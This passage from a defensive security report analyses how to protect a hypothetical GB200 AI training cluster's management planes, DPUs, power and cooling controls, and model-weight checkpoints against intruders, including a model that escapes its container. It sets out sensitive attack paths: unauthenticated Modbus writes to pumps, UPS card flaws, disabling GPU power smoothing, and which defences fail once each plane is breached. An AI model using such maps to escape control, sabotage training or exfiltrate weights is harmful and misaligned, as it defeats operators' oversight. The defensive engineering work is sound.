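Without a limit, someone could wipe all 4,032 trays within minutes. The training run stops with or without the limit, but with it, staff who catch the wipe in the first ten minutes have only 80 trays to reinstall, and a cluster with enough spare racks could resume from its last checkpoint almost immediately. The limit is only useful if an alarm goes off as soon as someone reaches it.

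Several details determine whether the limit works:

- It should cover any ten-minute period. If the count restarts on the clock, an intruder can wipe 80 trays just before it restarts and 80 just after.
- It should add up the commands from all accounts, or the intruder will use several.
- It should count the trays affected. Switching off a rack's power takes out 18 trays, so the limit allows four racks.

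NVIDIA's Infra Controller already has some limits on how quickly updates can spread. Version 2.1 can roll out site-wide changes in phases, each covering a chosen share of the racks. Operators can also cap how many machines update automatically at once, but these caps are unset by default. Another setting limits firmware installations to 16 at a time. If each took 20 minutes, malicious firmware would take 84 hours to reach every tray. These settings protect well against mistakes, but an intruder who controls the Infra Controller could change them.

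A limit that survives such an intruder has to run on a separate gateway between the Infra Controller and the BMCs. The gateway would hold the real BMC passwords, and the Infra Controller would have only a login to the gateway. Since the Infra Controller's wiping process includes a forced restart, the gateway can detect a wipe by counting restarts. An operator could safely test the limit with the simulator that comes with version 2.1. NVIDIA has run the simulator with 13,500 simulated controllers, slightly more than the 12,096 in the invented cluster.

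The limit also slows legitimate work. The delay is tolerable for a routine group of 11 racks, whose 198 trays would start in three batches over 20 minutes. But an urgent firmware update on all 224 racks would take more than eight hours instead of about two. At $48,000 an hour for idle GPUs, the extra time could cost around $300,000, so two people should be able to lift the limit for one named operation.

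Some attacks do not pass through the gateway. An intruder with administrator rights in Slurm can run a deletion program on every server at once. The scheduler cannot prevent this by limiting the number of servers per job, because a real training job uses them all. A single command to the storage system may be enough to delete the checkpoints, so the storage system needs its own protection against deletion.

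### Enforcing rules on the DPU

The Infra Controller also supplies the DPU's rules, which can stay in force after an intruder takes over the server. Every 30 seconds, an agent on each DPU fetches the DPU's network settings from the central service and applies them. NVIDIA's *Operational Principles* assumes that the server itself is untrustworthy.

In the hypothetical cluster, the DPU's rules could allow a compute tray to connect only to storage, the scheduler and a few internal services. A model that escaped from its container could not then connect to the internet through the front-end network.

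Separating the DPU from the server makes an attack much harder, which is a good enough reason to do it. But NVIDIA's claim that nothing running on the server can influence or compromise the DPU is too strong. The DPU has to process packets from the server, and any flaw in the code that processes them is open to attack. In the *Noisy Neighbor* tests, programs on a server also slowed traffic through a BlueField-3 adapter.

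The design protects the network from the servers but gives the Infra Controller even more power. An intruder who took over the controller could send new rules to every DPU in about 30 seconds. One remedy is to also put a few permanent rules, such as a ban on internet connections, in the front-end switches, under different administrator accounts.

### Amazon's Nitro system

Amazon Web Services (AWS) took the same idea further with its Nitro system, which moves networking, storage and server management onto cards that AWS designed itself. AWS says that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to a Nitro server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Engineers can use only a fixed set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. In 2023 the security consultancy NCC Group reviewed the design for AWS and found no gaps that would undermine these claims. Because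 this was a design review, it is weaker evidence of how the servers behave in practice.

| | DPUs with the Infra Controller | AWS Nitro |
|---|---|---|
| Can staff log in? | Yes, with the right credentials | No, according to AWS |
| How commands arrive | The DPU's agent asks for settings every 30 seconds | The card waits for commands and never opens a connection itself |
| What it controls | Front-end network traffic | Networking, storage and server management |
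| Who can use it | Anyone who buys the hardware | AWS and its customers |

Removing logins prevents people from using a command line to do things nobody planned for, such as copying memory to a file. If servers accept only a fixed set of commands, the operator can review each one in advance. An intruder can still misuse a permitted command, for example by sending "erase this server" to thousands of servers.

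Other operators cannot buy Nitro, but they can copy the principle by building the compute trays' operating system without remote logins, collecting error reports automatically, and reinstalling the system on any tray that malfunctions. But new hardware fails in unexpected ways, and engineers often need to log in to a machine to find out why. AWS has very large engineering teams to build diagnostic tools in advance. A smaller operator could start by blocking logins to trays that are running jobs, and allow them only after removing a tray from the cluster and revoking its credentials.

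### The case against relying on DPUs

Each DPU is another computer to defend. NVIDIA tracks four pieces of firmware per DPU, so a GB200 cluster with 8,064 DPUs has 32,256 to keep up to date. By default, the Infra Controller does not turn on Secure Boot when it installs a DPU. In NVIDIA's design for servers that the operator does not trust, administrators manage each DPU through its own BMC. On BlueField-3 cards, those BMCs may have September's OpenBMC flaws.

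A compromised DPU could be worse than a compromised server. The server's front-end traffic passes through the DPU, so it could copy checkpoints on their way to storage unless the server encrypts them first. Security software on the server would not detect the copying.

An operator with a single tenant could instead put all the rules on the front-end switches, which leaves far fewer devices to protect. This works well when the rules stay the same for months, but it is less practical when customers come and go, because every change means reconfiguring switches that other customers depend on.

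The argument against using DPUs is weaker for the invented cluster because NVIDIA's racks include them. Their firmware and BMCs are present even if the operator doesn't use the DPUs to enforce rules, so leaving them unused would keep most of the risk and give up the benefit. The operator should turn on Secure Boot, keep the DPUs' BMCs as isolated as the servers' own, and encrypt checkpoints before they leave the server.

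## Protecting power and cooling controls

An intruder can halt a training run by stopping the coolant pumps. This takes no command to any server, so limiting how many trays one command can wipe does not prevent it. NIST's draft on AI data centres leaves out power and cooling equipment, but the Foundation for American Innovation considers protecting it more important when the attacker may be a state.

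### From the grid connection to the chip

Electricity reaches a large site at high or medium voltage. Switchgear, a set of large circuit breakers, connects the site to the grid and disconnects faulty sections. Transformers lower the voltage. Uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs) run the equipment from batteries during an interruption, usually until generators start. Power shelves in the rack convert the supply to direct current, and regulators next to each chip lower the voltage to about one volt.

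A cold plate on each chip transfers heat to coolant, which carries it to a coolant distribution unit (CDU). There the heat passes into a separate water loop, and chillers or outdoor coolers remove it. *The Anatomy of a Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling System* (Schulz and Ye, 2026) points out that customers, equipment makers and the building owner have to agree on temperature, pressure and flow. In a rented building, each of them could easily assume that another is securing the CDUs.

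A building management system supervises the cooling plant. Above it, monitoring software collects readings from the UPSs, racks and cooling equipment on one screen.

| Equipment | Purpose | What a false command could do |
|---|---|---|
| Switchgear | Connects the site to the grid | Disconnect the whole site |
| UPS | Bridges interruptions | Switch off everything it supplies |
| Power shelf | Supplies one rack | Switch off the rack |
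| Chiller | Cools the building's water | Let every loop warm up |
| CDU | Pumps coolant through racks | Stop or slow the flow |
| Building management system | Sets targets for the cooling plant | Any of the cooling effects above |
| Monitoring software | Collects readings | Nothing, unless it also holds logins that allow changes |

### Protocols without a login

Many of these controllers use Modbus, which dates from 1979. A Modbus request contains the number of a device, a code for reading or writing, the number of a register (a memory slot) and, for a write, the new value. It has no field for a password or signature. A controller that receives a correctly formed request to change a pump's speed therefore cannot verify whether the building management system or an intruder's laptop sent it. Older versions of BACnet, a protocol for building equipment, have much the same weakness.

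This design was reasonable for a private cable in a locked plant room. Now the same requests often travel over Ethernet, so one compromised machine on the facility network might reach all 224 CDUs in the invented cluster. Secure versions of both protocols use certificates, but operators often keep the old version running so that new equipment can communicate with older pumps and chillers, which may stay in service for 15 years or more.

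Since the protocol does not check requests, the network has to. Part of this is easy with Modbus, because a firewall can read the function code in each request and block all writes except those from the building management system.

### Flaws found since 2025

Secure protocols would not fix the web pages and remote services that manufacturers add to their controllers. Recent advisories include these:

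| Published | Equipment | Severity | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Vertiv network cards for UPSs (CVE-2025-46412 and CVE-2025-41426) | 9.3 | Access without a login, possibly running code on the card | RDU101 1.9.1.2 or IS-UNITY 8.4.3.1 |
| July 2025 | Schneider Electric's Data Center Expert, a monitoring product | 9.5 | Disrupted operations, access to data | Manufacturer's update |
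| June 2026 | Trane Tracer SC+ cooling controller (CVE-2026-28252) | 9.2 | Full control through a remote service | Version 6.30.2313 |

Most reports give the Vertiv flaws a severity score of 9.8, which comes from an older version of the scale. CISA's *Vertiv Liebert RDU101 and UNITY* (2025) listed no known public exploitation when it was published. The security company Claroty found both flaws. Its report, *Attacking UPS Network Cards to Take Down Data Centers*, describes a narrower demonstration than the title suggests. The researchers bought a second-hand card but could not afford the UPS it plugs into, so they powered the card on a workbench. They changed its password without logging in and then reached the pages that configure a UPS. On a connected UPS, one setting turns off the output. The researchers did not switch off a real UPS, but their conclusion that an intruder could is convincing.

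Claroty also warns that an entire facility could go down. An intruder would need to reach every UPS to cause that, but could stop a synchronous training job by using a single UPS to cut power to a few racks.

The Trane flaw is in a service that lets the manufacturer's staff connect remotely. Refindustry's *Danfoss, Copeland and Trane address controller security vulnerabilities* reports that the service is off by default and that the flaw matters only where someone has turned it on. MITRE's *CVE-2026-28252* gives the fixed version. Claroty sells protection for this kind of equipment and benefits from attention to these flaws, but its *New Research Reveals Vulnerabilities in Data Center Equipment* (2026) reports that both manufacturers had fixed them before publication.

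Monitoring software deserves at least as much care, because it often holds logins for all the equipment it monitors. CISA's *Schneider Electric EcoStruxture IT Data Center Expert* (2025) lists six kinds of flaw in one product, some of which let an attacker run commands. Uptime Institute (2025) counted 27 published flaws in three such products between December 2024 and August 2025, and all three manufacturers responded within two months.

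Security flaws in power equipment have been publicly known since at least 2022. *Like Lightning from the Cloud* (Levy, 2022) presented TLStorm, three critical flaws in APC's Smart-UPS line that let attackers run code on a UPS from the internet and possibly damage it. In March that year, NCSC Ireland (2022) told organizations to list all their UPSs and take them off the internet. SecurityWeek later reported nine flaws in CyberPower's power-management software and Dataprobe's rack power units.

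### Attacks and accidents

The clearest real attacks on this kind of equipment were on electricity grids. Levy's slides describe one that left more than 230,000 people without power. Before cutting the power, the attackers reconfigured the UPSs that backed up the grid's control centres. CyberScoop's *Why ‘secure-by-design’ systems are non-negotiable in the AI era*, an opinion piece by a director at a security company, reports that attackers compromised control equipment and communications gateways at Polish substations and smaller energy sites in December 2025. An attacker with those skills could probably operate a data centre's controls too, since much of the equipment is similar.

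Accidents are better evidence of how much damage an attack could do than of how likely one is. A fire in 2021 destroyed an OVHcloud data centre in Strasbourg and disrupted services for thousands of customers. Smaller failures can start with the coolant. StorageReview's *ASHRAE TC 9.9 Flags Four Ways Direct-to-Chip Cooling Loops Go Wrong* explains that most systems are designed around a mixture with 25% propylene glycol. If the mixture drifts from that concentration, the pumps and heat exchanger perform differently, and the coolant distribution unit's controls can become unstable. Staff investigating an erratic pump should therefore test the coolant as well as look for signs of intrusion.

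### How quickly a rack overheats

When the flow of coolant stops, the GPUs keep producing heat. A simple estimate of how fast the coolant warms is:

rate of warming = power ÷ (mass of coolant × specific heat)

Suppose a 132-kilowatt rack and its loop hold 30 litres of the usual glycol mixture. That weighs about 30.6 kilograms, and each kilogram needs about 3.9 kilojoules to warm by 1 °C. The coolant would warm by 132 ÷ (30.6 × 3.9), or about 1.1 °C, each second, and so by 20 °C in about 18 seconds.

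Some of the assumptions are too pessimistic. According to HPE's figures, only 115 of the 132 kilowatts go into the liquid. The metal in the rack also absorbs heat, and a shared loop may contain much more coolant.

| Assumptions | Rate of warming | Time to warm by 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 132 kW into 30 litres | 1.1 °C/s | 18 seconds |
| 115 kW into 30 litres | 0.96 °C/s | 21 seconds |
| The same, plus 200 kg of metal | 0.52 °C/s | 38 seconds |
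| The same metal, but 300 litres per rack | 0.09 °C/s | 3 minutes 45 seconds |

The last row applies only if the pumps are still running, for example after a chiller fails. If the pumps stop, coolant elsewhere in the loop cannot reach the chips.

The estimate optimistically assumes that all the coolant warms evenly, but the small amount inside the cold plates heats first. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* claims that a high-power chip can reach its limit in under a second. Vertiv sells backup power for cooling systems and gives no supporting measurements, but the claim is physically plausible for a chip with almost no coolant around it.

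*Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers*, a 2017 conference paper by Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, describes a test that switched off both pumps on a rack of 14 servers. Processors rated at 160 watts and running at full load began throttling, or slowing down to protect themselves, after 23 seconds with coolant at 45 °C and after 34 seconds at 20 °C. At a quarter of full load, throttling began after 56 and 82 seconds, respectively. Reducing the load therefore gained more time than starting with colder coolant. When only one pump stopped, the other maintained about 68% of the flow.

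Recent GPUs use a kilowatt or more, and there seems to be little public data on them. In late 2025, ASHRAE, the engineering society that writes much of the guidance on cooling, sought bids to test chips of up to 1,000 watts. The call for bids, *Data Center Direct-to-Chip Liquid Cooling Resiliency*, says that nobody has published acceptable rates of temperature rise for direct-to-chip cooling. It also says that liquid-cooled servers throttle after about 30 seconds, while air-cooled servers typically warm up over five to ten minutes.

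An operator can measure its margin before training starts by stopping one coolant distribution unit (CDU) while a few trays run at reduced power. The rest of the cooling plant also needs testing. The engineering company Cundall checked its model of a chilled-water system against a live power-loss test in October 2025 (*Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling*). In the model, the chillers closest to the computers received warm water sooner than the others, a difference that a building-wide average would hide.

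### Which protections have to be local

Eighteen seconds is too short for a person to read an alarm and decide what to do. A command over the network might arrive in time, but not if an intruder controls the network. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) estimates that a 5-kilowatt unit in space without cooling would use up a 25 °C margin in about a minute. It similarly concludes that hardware must cut the power within seconds because moving the work elsewhere takes too long.

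These protections should therefore work with every network cable unplugged:

- Each GPU throttles, then shuts down, on the reading of its own temperature sensor.
- A CDU starts its spare pump if the first one fails, and keeps its last safe settings if the building management system goes silent.
- A switch in the rack cuts the power if coolant leaks or stops flowing.
- Breakers disconnect faults, UPSs switch to battery and generators start without waiting for a command.

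The pumps need backup power as well. According to ASHRAE, cooling systems typically have no UPS for pumps or chillers, so in a power cut the GPUs could keep producing heat with no coolant moving. Putting CDU pumps on a UPS costs much less than doing the same for chillers, because the pumps use far less power. Schneider Electric's *Liquid cooling failures in AI data centers* (2026) also recommends spare pumps and storage tanks on both loops. Stored cold coolant helps only if a pump can circulate it, so backup power for the pumps takes priority.

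### Why training makes a site's power swing

Cooling has to respond within seconds, and a training job can change its power use even faster. In each training step, the GPUs all calculate at nearly full power, then exchange results at much lower power. They do this in sync, so their power swings add up. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

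*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a power swing of 667 watts per GPU for NVIDIA's older H100, measured at the grid, or 10.8 megawatts for 16,128 GPUs. The GB200 uses more power per GPU, so the hypothetical cluster's swings would probably be larger.

The frequency of load changes matters as much as their size. A grid's generators and long transmission lines tend to oscillate at certain natural frequencies, and a load that changes at one of them can build up a large oscillation, as repeated small pushes do on a swing. Choukse and colleagues measured most of the load variation at 0.2 to 3 cycles a second. Long transmission lines oscillate at less than one cycle a second, and generators close to each other at roughly 1 to 2.5. The shafts of large turbines have natural frequencies from about seven cycles a second upwards, and a sustained oscillation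 at those frequencies could crack them.

In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida drove oscillations of this kind with swings of about 200 megawatts, without causing serious disruption. Matching those swings would take roughly 300,000 H100s working together. One cluster of 16,128 GPUs is therefore unlikely to endanger a large grid by itself, but it could exceed its utility's limits or strain the site's own equipment.

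Choukse and colleagues compare three remedies:

| Remedy | How it works | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Gives idle GPUs extra calculations | Slows training by up to 5%, and a fault may crash the job |
| GPU power smoothing | Sets a minimum power and limits how fast power changes | Used 10.5% more energy in one simulation |
| Storage in the rack | Charges when demand is low and discharges when it is high | Extra hardware and space |

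One recommendation is to combine energy storage in the racks with power smoothing on the GPUs. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) instead describes software that runs continuously and, on a large cluster, completely removed the power pulses caused by training.

### What grid operators now ask for

Utilities also limit how fast a site may change its demand. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of 10 megawatts a minute for Alberta's grid operator and up to 60 for Denmark's. The invented cluster would take about three minutes to reach its full 29.6 megawatts at Alberta's limit, and about 30 seconds at Denmark's highest. A crashed job can drop most of its load in about a second, but NVIDIA says power plants take between one and 90 minutes to respond.

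Sudden losses of demand have already worried the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid. *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability* (Cuthrell, 2026) reports events in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load disappeared within seconds. Planning studies had not predicted such losses, according to NERC (2026).

On 4 May 2026 NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), its most serious kind of alert. In it, NERC asks grid companies to collect computing sites' maximum ramp rates and UPS settings, test new sites at 10% above and below normal voltage where possible, and install fault recorders. These actions are not mandatory, and the alert does not go to data centres. But NERC plans to register computing sites of at least 20 megawatts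 connected at 60 kilovolts or more, which could include the invented cluster. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) gives a December target for adopting a binding standard.

The alert creates security risks that operators should plan for. NERC wants grid companies to be able to send instructions by voice, through control-system links or by other means. A link that can directly reduce a site's power gives intruders another way in, so it is safer to use a phone call or a one-way message that a person on site acts on. The UPS settings also become sensitive once another company holds a copy.

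### How an intruder could make the swings worse

Someone who controls the jobs or the power settings could probably enlarge the swings in power draw. This is an inference from how the controls work, since Choukse and colleagues treat the swings as a side effect of training, not as a means of attack.

GPU power smoothing is the most obvious target. Developers can set it from inside the server, and a cloud provider can set it through the management network. At the highest setting, each GPU's power draw still varies by about 20% of its rated power, compared with about 86% for an H100 without smoothing. Turning smoothing off could therefore make the swings about four times as large. An intruder who controls the scheduler could also cause swings by repeatedly stopping and restarting jobs. In GB200 GPUs, the smoothing feature has a limited life, recorded by a built-in counter, so an intruder could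 wear it out.

An administrator might innocently turn smoothing off to save energy. If smoothing added 10.5% to the hypothetical cluster's consumption, the extra 3 megawatts or so would cost more than $2 million a year at an assumed $80 per megawatt-hour. Any change to the smoothing settings, whoever makes it, should trigger an alarm, and only one account should be able to change them on all racks at once.

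*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* proposes checking a job's expected power swings before it starts. This check would catch mistakes, but an intruder who controls the scheduler could skip it, so the site also needs a grid-connection meter that the cluster's administrators cannot alter. Choukse and colleagues suggest a backstop that detects dangerous frequencies and slows the job, or disconnects circuits if that fails. Because the backstop can switch off much of the site, it belongs with the protected power controls and should accept no commands from the cluster.

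### Dividing the facility network into zones

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Engineers using it group equipment with similar security needs into zones and list every permitted connection, called a conduit, between zones. They also give each zone a target security level from 1 to 4, which is a different scale from RAND's SL1 to SL5.

For the invented cluster, the zones might be:

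| Zone | Equipment | Commands it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Switchgear and its protective relays | None over the network; engineers change settings on site |
| Backup power | UPSs, batteries and generators | Start signals by wire from the switchgear |
| Cooling plant | Chillers, water pumps and outdoor coolers | Targets from the building management system, within fixed limits |
| Rack cooling | 224 CDUs | The same |
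| Supervision | Building management system | Logins through the facility's own jump host |
| Monitoring | Monitoring software and Mission Control | No control over the other zones; it only receives readings |

A contributed article in CyberScoop recommends a similar separation of building management from generators, batteries and grid protection. The operator first needs a complete list of controllers, with their firmware versions and the connections they use. Monitoring the network for a few weeks will reveal most of those connections, but it can easily miss rare ones, such as those used in the monthly generator test. Blocking them could cause the failure that the zones are meant to prevent, so the operator should spend at least a month logging the connections that the new rules would forbid before blocking any.

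Readings should leave the facility network through a data diode. Modbus controllers send readings only in response to a request, and a request cannot pass inward through the diode. A small collector inside the facility network therefore has to poll each controller and send copies of its readings outward.

One drawback is that remote engineers can watch a temperature rise but cannot change anything. Someone has to be on site day and night, which takes about five people for each post. At an assumed $100,000 a year per person, each post costs $500,000 a year, about the same as ten and a half hours of idle GPUs.

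IEEE's *Review of Industry Efforts and Standards* (2026) says that data centres still need standards for power distribution, cooling and grid connections. Until those exist, each operator has to decide where the zones end.

### Safety cut-outs, vendors and working by hand

A safety cut-out should use a physical sensor wired to a switch, with no software that an intruder could change over the network. Equipment should also fail in a safe position. For example, Alkharabsheh and colleagues chose a control valve that opens if it fails, so a fault would not cut off the building's water.

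Cut-outs sometimes act by mistake. If each of the 224 racks had one false alarm in ten years, the cluster would lose a rack about every 16 days. Fitting three sensors and requiring two to agree would prevent most of these false alarms. The extra sensors are probably worth buying, because frequent false alarms may tempt staff to disconnect the cut-out.

Manufacturers' technicians often need access to a chiller or UPS. They should connect through the facility's jump host to one device, for a few hours, while an employee watches. Trane's remote service shows why remote access should normally be off. Some devices don't need a network card. Claroty notes that many UPSs come without one, and an operator could instead use simple electrical contacts that signal "on battery" and "battery low".

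The operator also has to practise running the plant without its computers. If switching a CDU to manual control takes two minutes, switching all 224 would take one person seven and a half hours, or ten people 45 minutes, which is far too slow at full load. The CDUs therefore have to keep pumping by themselves while staff reduce the load and take over the chillers and main pumps first. A useful drill is to disconnect the building management system for an hour during a planned stop in training, with a few racks running test jobs. This should show whether the CDUs keep their settings and whether the valve labels match the drawings.

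### Connecting cooling to the scheduler

Some operators would rather connect cooling more closely to the software that schedules jobs, so that cooling can adjust before a job starts instead of after a temperature sensor detects the heat. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) models six racks that share one CDU and sets each rack's coolant flow according to the kind of job it runs. *ETCInfer* (2026) schedules inference requests and cooling together, and estimates how long each GPU has before it throttles.

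Operators also have a commercial reason to let software reduce a data centre's power use on request, since they might then get a grid connection and open much sooner. Song and colleagues put the wait for a new data centre in Virginia at seven years. They cite an analysis which found that the US grid could accept 76 gigawatts of new load if sites slightly reduced their power use at busy times.

These benefits are greatest where racks do different work. In a synchronous training run, nearly every rack produces the same heat for weeks, so adjusting the flow to each one helps much less. If the CDU pumps use 1% of the cluster's 29.6 megawatts and the scheduler could save half of that, the saving would be about $104,000 a year at $80 a megawatt-hour, which is the cost of a little over two hours of idle GPUs. Chillers use more energy, but they respond slowly and need only a rough forecast.

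An intruder in the scheduler could starve racks of coolant. Even without an intruder, opening or closing valves too fast can send a damaging pressure surge through a shared loop. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* therefore sets limits on valve speed and total flow that the controller must stay within.

An operator can get most of the benefit without giving the scheduler any control over the valves. The scheduler would send a forecast, such as "full load in five minutes", through a gateway that accepts only a few fixed messages. The cooling controller could increase the flow in response but never reduce it below what the measured temperature requires, and it would cool for full load if the forecasts stopped. The scheduler could also receive temperature readings and slow the job if the coolant started to warm. A false reading could still slow training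 but could not stop the pumps.

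## Which defences hold when one management plane is breached

A cooling controller that enforces its own minimum flow keeps the racks cool even after an intruder takes over the scheduler. Many other defences fail along with the plane they depend on. An operator can find these defences by assuming that an intruder has administrator rights on one plane and working out what the intruder could do next. The four breaches in this section take place on the GB200 version of the invented cluster, with an InfiniBand fabric, and assume that the operator has followed the advice so far.

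### The server BMC network

A management-plane breach could start on a single tray, for example when an intruder breaks out of a training job and takes over the tray's BMC. The intruder's next steps depend on which devices the management switches let that BMC contact.

| Management network | Other trays and switches within reach | Other management ports within reach, in the racks |
|---|---|---|
| Flat, with no internal barriers | 7,307 | 19,935 |
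| Isolated by rack | 26 | 88 |
| Isolated by port | None directly | None directly |

The middle column excludes the compromised tray from the cluster's total of 7,308 compute trays, NVLink switch trays and fabric switches, leaving 7,307. A rack has 27 trays, so isolation by rack leaves 26 others. These figures are for servers and switches on one management network. With separate networks, the figures fall to 4,031 and 17.

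Isolation by rack cuts an intruder's reach by more than 99%, but an intruder who can stop one rack can still stop a synchronous job, and that rack may hold a complete copy of the model. If its 72 GPUs share the 2-terabyte weights evenly, each of its 18 compute trays holds about 111 gigabytes. An intruder who used the BMCs to take over every tray might collect all the pieces, unless isolation by port blocked that path.

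Even then, a BMC has to be able to reply to the management nodes, so a flaw in how those nodes process its replies could expose the whole network. Missing port rules are less dangerous. If technicians miss the rule on 1% of the ports, or about 73, a BMC on one of them can send packets to every device, but the rules on the other ports still block the replies. It can exchange traffic in both directions only with devices on the other 72 ports that lack the rule.

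On rented servers, a flat network also connects customers to each other. Express Computer points out that even customers who rent whole machines may share a management network, which could in theory give an intruder a path between them.

A stolen login that works on all 12,096 BMCs is far worse than one compromised controller. With that login, an intruder could read sensors and screens, change firmware and boot settings, switch off every tray, and perhaps damage hardware with excessive voltage. A limit on fleet-wide commands fails if the intruder can bypass the gateway that enforces it.

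An intruder who has breached one management plane needs a second breach to steal a checkpoint, because the operator encrypts the files and the key server releases the key only to trays that pass attestation. The intruder has to get an altered tray past attestation or break into the key server.

The key server may be easy to break into because it has a BMC too. The storage servers and management nodes also have BMCs, and a technician could easily plug them all into the same management switches as the trays. The BMCs on these servers should have their own small network and different passwords from the trays' BMCs.

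### The fabric manager

An intruder who controls UFM can map the fabric, see which racks work together, and rewrite partitions and routes, or end the job at once by disconnecting all 16,128 adapters. Physical damage is unlikely unless UFM can update the switches' firmware.

If an attacker breaches the fabric manager, partition keys, management keys and the Infra Controller's check of the partitions offer no protection, because they all depend on it. The topology file fails too if it is on the same machine. BMCs, storage and cooling are on other networks and keep working normally.

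An intruder who controls the fabric manager can reroute packets but does not normally receive them. To read gradients or weights, the intruder also needs a compromised switch on the new route or a server with valid memory keys. End-to-end encryption would make intercepted packets unreadable, but it is not available on InfiniBand.

The attacker then has to get the data out of the building. The fabric manager's server has an adapter on the fabric, so it should have no front-end connection. With both, it could receive the data and send it out.

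There seems to be no public account of an intruder taking over a GPU cluster's fabric manager, so this analysis is based on how the software works. A Foundation for American Innovation report lists fabric management among the systems from which a breach could spread, but it reviews security standards rather than studying breaches.

### The provisioning controller

An intruder who takes over the Infra Controller also gains the access from both previous breaches, because the controller holds the credentials for both planes. If the storage system accepts the controller's identity tokens, the intruder could create one for a fake training job and use it to download checkpoints.

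Many defences fail once a management plane is breached. Port isolation has to let the controller through, and a 20-character BMC password does not stop an attacker who can look it up.

Only the defences that the controller cannot reconfigure still work. The limit on fleet-wide commands runs on a separate gateway, and different administrators manage the permanent rules in the front-end switches. The downloaded checkpoints are unreadable without a key from the key server.

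To get that key, the intruder needs either the key that signs operating-system images or control of the list of approved measurements. Either might let an altered tray pass attestation, so protecting the people who maintain the list is as important as protecting the people who run the controller.

An attacker who has breached one management plane can sabotage the cluster without breaching another. The limit would slow a wipe, but the attacker could use new DPU rules to cut every tray off from storage in about 30 seconds. The operator could reverse that by restoring the old rules, whereas malicious firmware might take weeks to remove.

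### The building management system

Power and temperature readings would show an intruder when training starts and stops. The intruder could also change the targets for chillers and coolant distribution units (CDUs). If the coolant gets too warm, the GPUs slow down and then switch off, which protects them but ends the job. No defence in the cluster can keep the job running at full speed without cooling.

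When the building management system is breached, the control room's screens are unreliable because that system supplies their readings. Staff can compare those readings with the GPUs' own temperature sensors, which report through the BMC network.

To damage equipment, the intruder would probably also have to take over the controllers inside the CDUs or chillers, which enforce the permitted range of settings. Safety cut-outs with no network connection would still work, and someone would have to be in the building to disable them.

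An intruder on the facility network cannot reach the weights unless a machine connects that network to the servers. The most likely such machine is a Mission Control node with access to both. If readings leave the facility network through a data diode, the intruder cannot reach that node from the facility side.

### The four planes against eight defences

In this table, a defence "holds" if it still does its job against someone who controls the plane at the top of the column.

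| Defence | Server BMC network | Fabric manager | Provisioning controller | Building management system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port isolation between BMCs | Partly holds: confines one BMC, but not a management node | Holds: the switches have a separate management network | Fails: the rules have to admit the controller | Holds: the facility network has no path to the BMCs |
| Fabric partitions | Partly holds: a compromised tray keeps its own membership | Fails: the intruder writes the membership tables | Fails: the controller has the fabric manager's login | Holds: the system has no login to the fabric |
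| Attestation by a separate verifier | Partly holds: misses code that enters memory later | Partly holds: covers firmware, not routes | Partly holds: covers start-up, not programs launched later | Fails: most pump and chiller controllers cannot attest |
| Encrypted checkpoints | Partly holds: the key server's BMC may be on this network | Holds: the files and keys are on other networks | Partly holds: an altered tray that passes attestation gets the key | Holds: no path to the files or keys |
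| Checkpoint copies that nobody can delete early | Partly holds: storage servers have BMCs too | Holds: no login to storage | Partly holds: the controller may also manage storage servers | Holds: no login to storage |
| Limit on fleet-wide commands | Fails: the intruder can bypass the gateway | Fails: route changes do not pass through it | Partly holds: slows a wipe, but not new DPU rules | Fails: pump commands do not pass through it |
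| Limit on outbound data | Holds: separate hardware enforces it | Holds: separate hardware enforces it | Holds: the controller cannot configure it | Partly holds: a cooling vendor's link may bypass it |
| Wired safety cut-outs | Partly holds: they detect heat and leaks, not harmful voltage | Holds: no connection to the fabric | Partly holds: same gap as for BMCs | Holds: they have no software to change |

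None of the eight defences holds in all four columns. The limit on outbound data comes closest, which is a good reason to adopt it even though RAND's experts disagreed about its value.

Five defences fully hold against an intruder in the fabric manager, and five against an intruder in the building management system. Only one fully holds when the BMC network is breached, and only one when the provisioning controller is. Some of the weak marks are easy to improve. Moving the BMCs of the key server and storage servers to their own network would change two marks in the first column from "partly holds" to "holds". The provisioning column is harder to improve, because the controller needs most of its powers to do its job.

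### Why the layers have to be independent

Suppose an attack has to get through two layers of defence, and each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both fail in one attack in a hundred (0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that both layers trust the same login system, and intruders breach that system in 5% of attacks. In those cases, both layers fail together. In the other 95%, they fail together one time in a hundred as before:

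0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595, or about 6%

The shared login makes the combined defence about six times as likely to fail. It also changes what is worth buying.

| Arrangement | Chance that every layer fails |
|---|---|
| Two layers, no shared login | 1% |
| Two layers that trust one login system | 6.0% |
| Three layers that trust one login system | 5.1% |
| Two layers with separate login systems | 2.1% |
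| Two layers, only one of which uses a login system | 1.5% |

Adding a third layer that relies on the same login system barely reduces the risk. Even eight layers, the number RAND requires for SL5, would leave it at 5%. Making one of the two existing layers independent of the login system reduces the risk to 1.5% and may cost less than adding a layer. If that isn't possible, the operator can protect the login system better. Lowering the risk of a login system breach from 5% to 1% would bring the total risk to about 2%.

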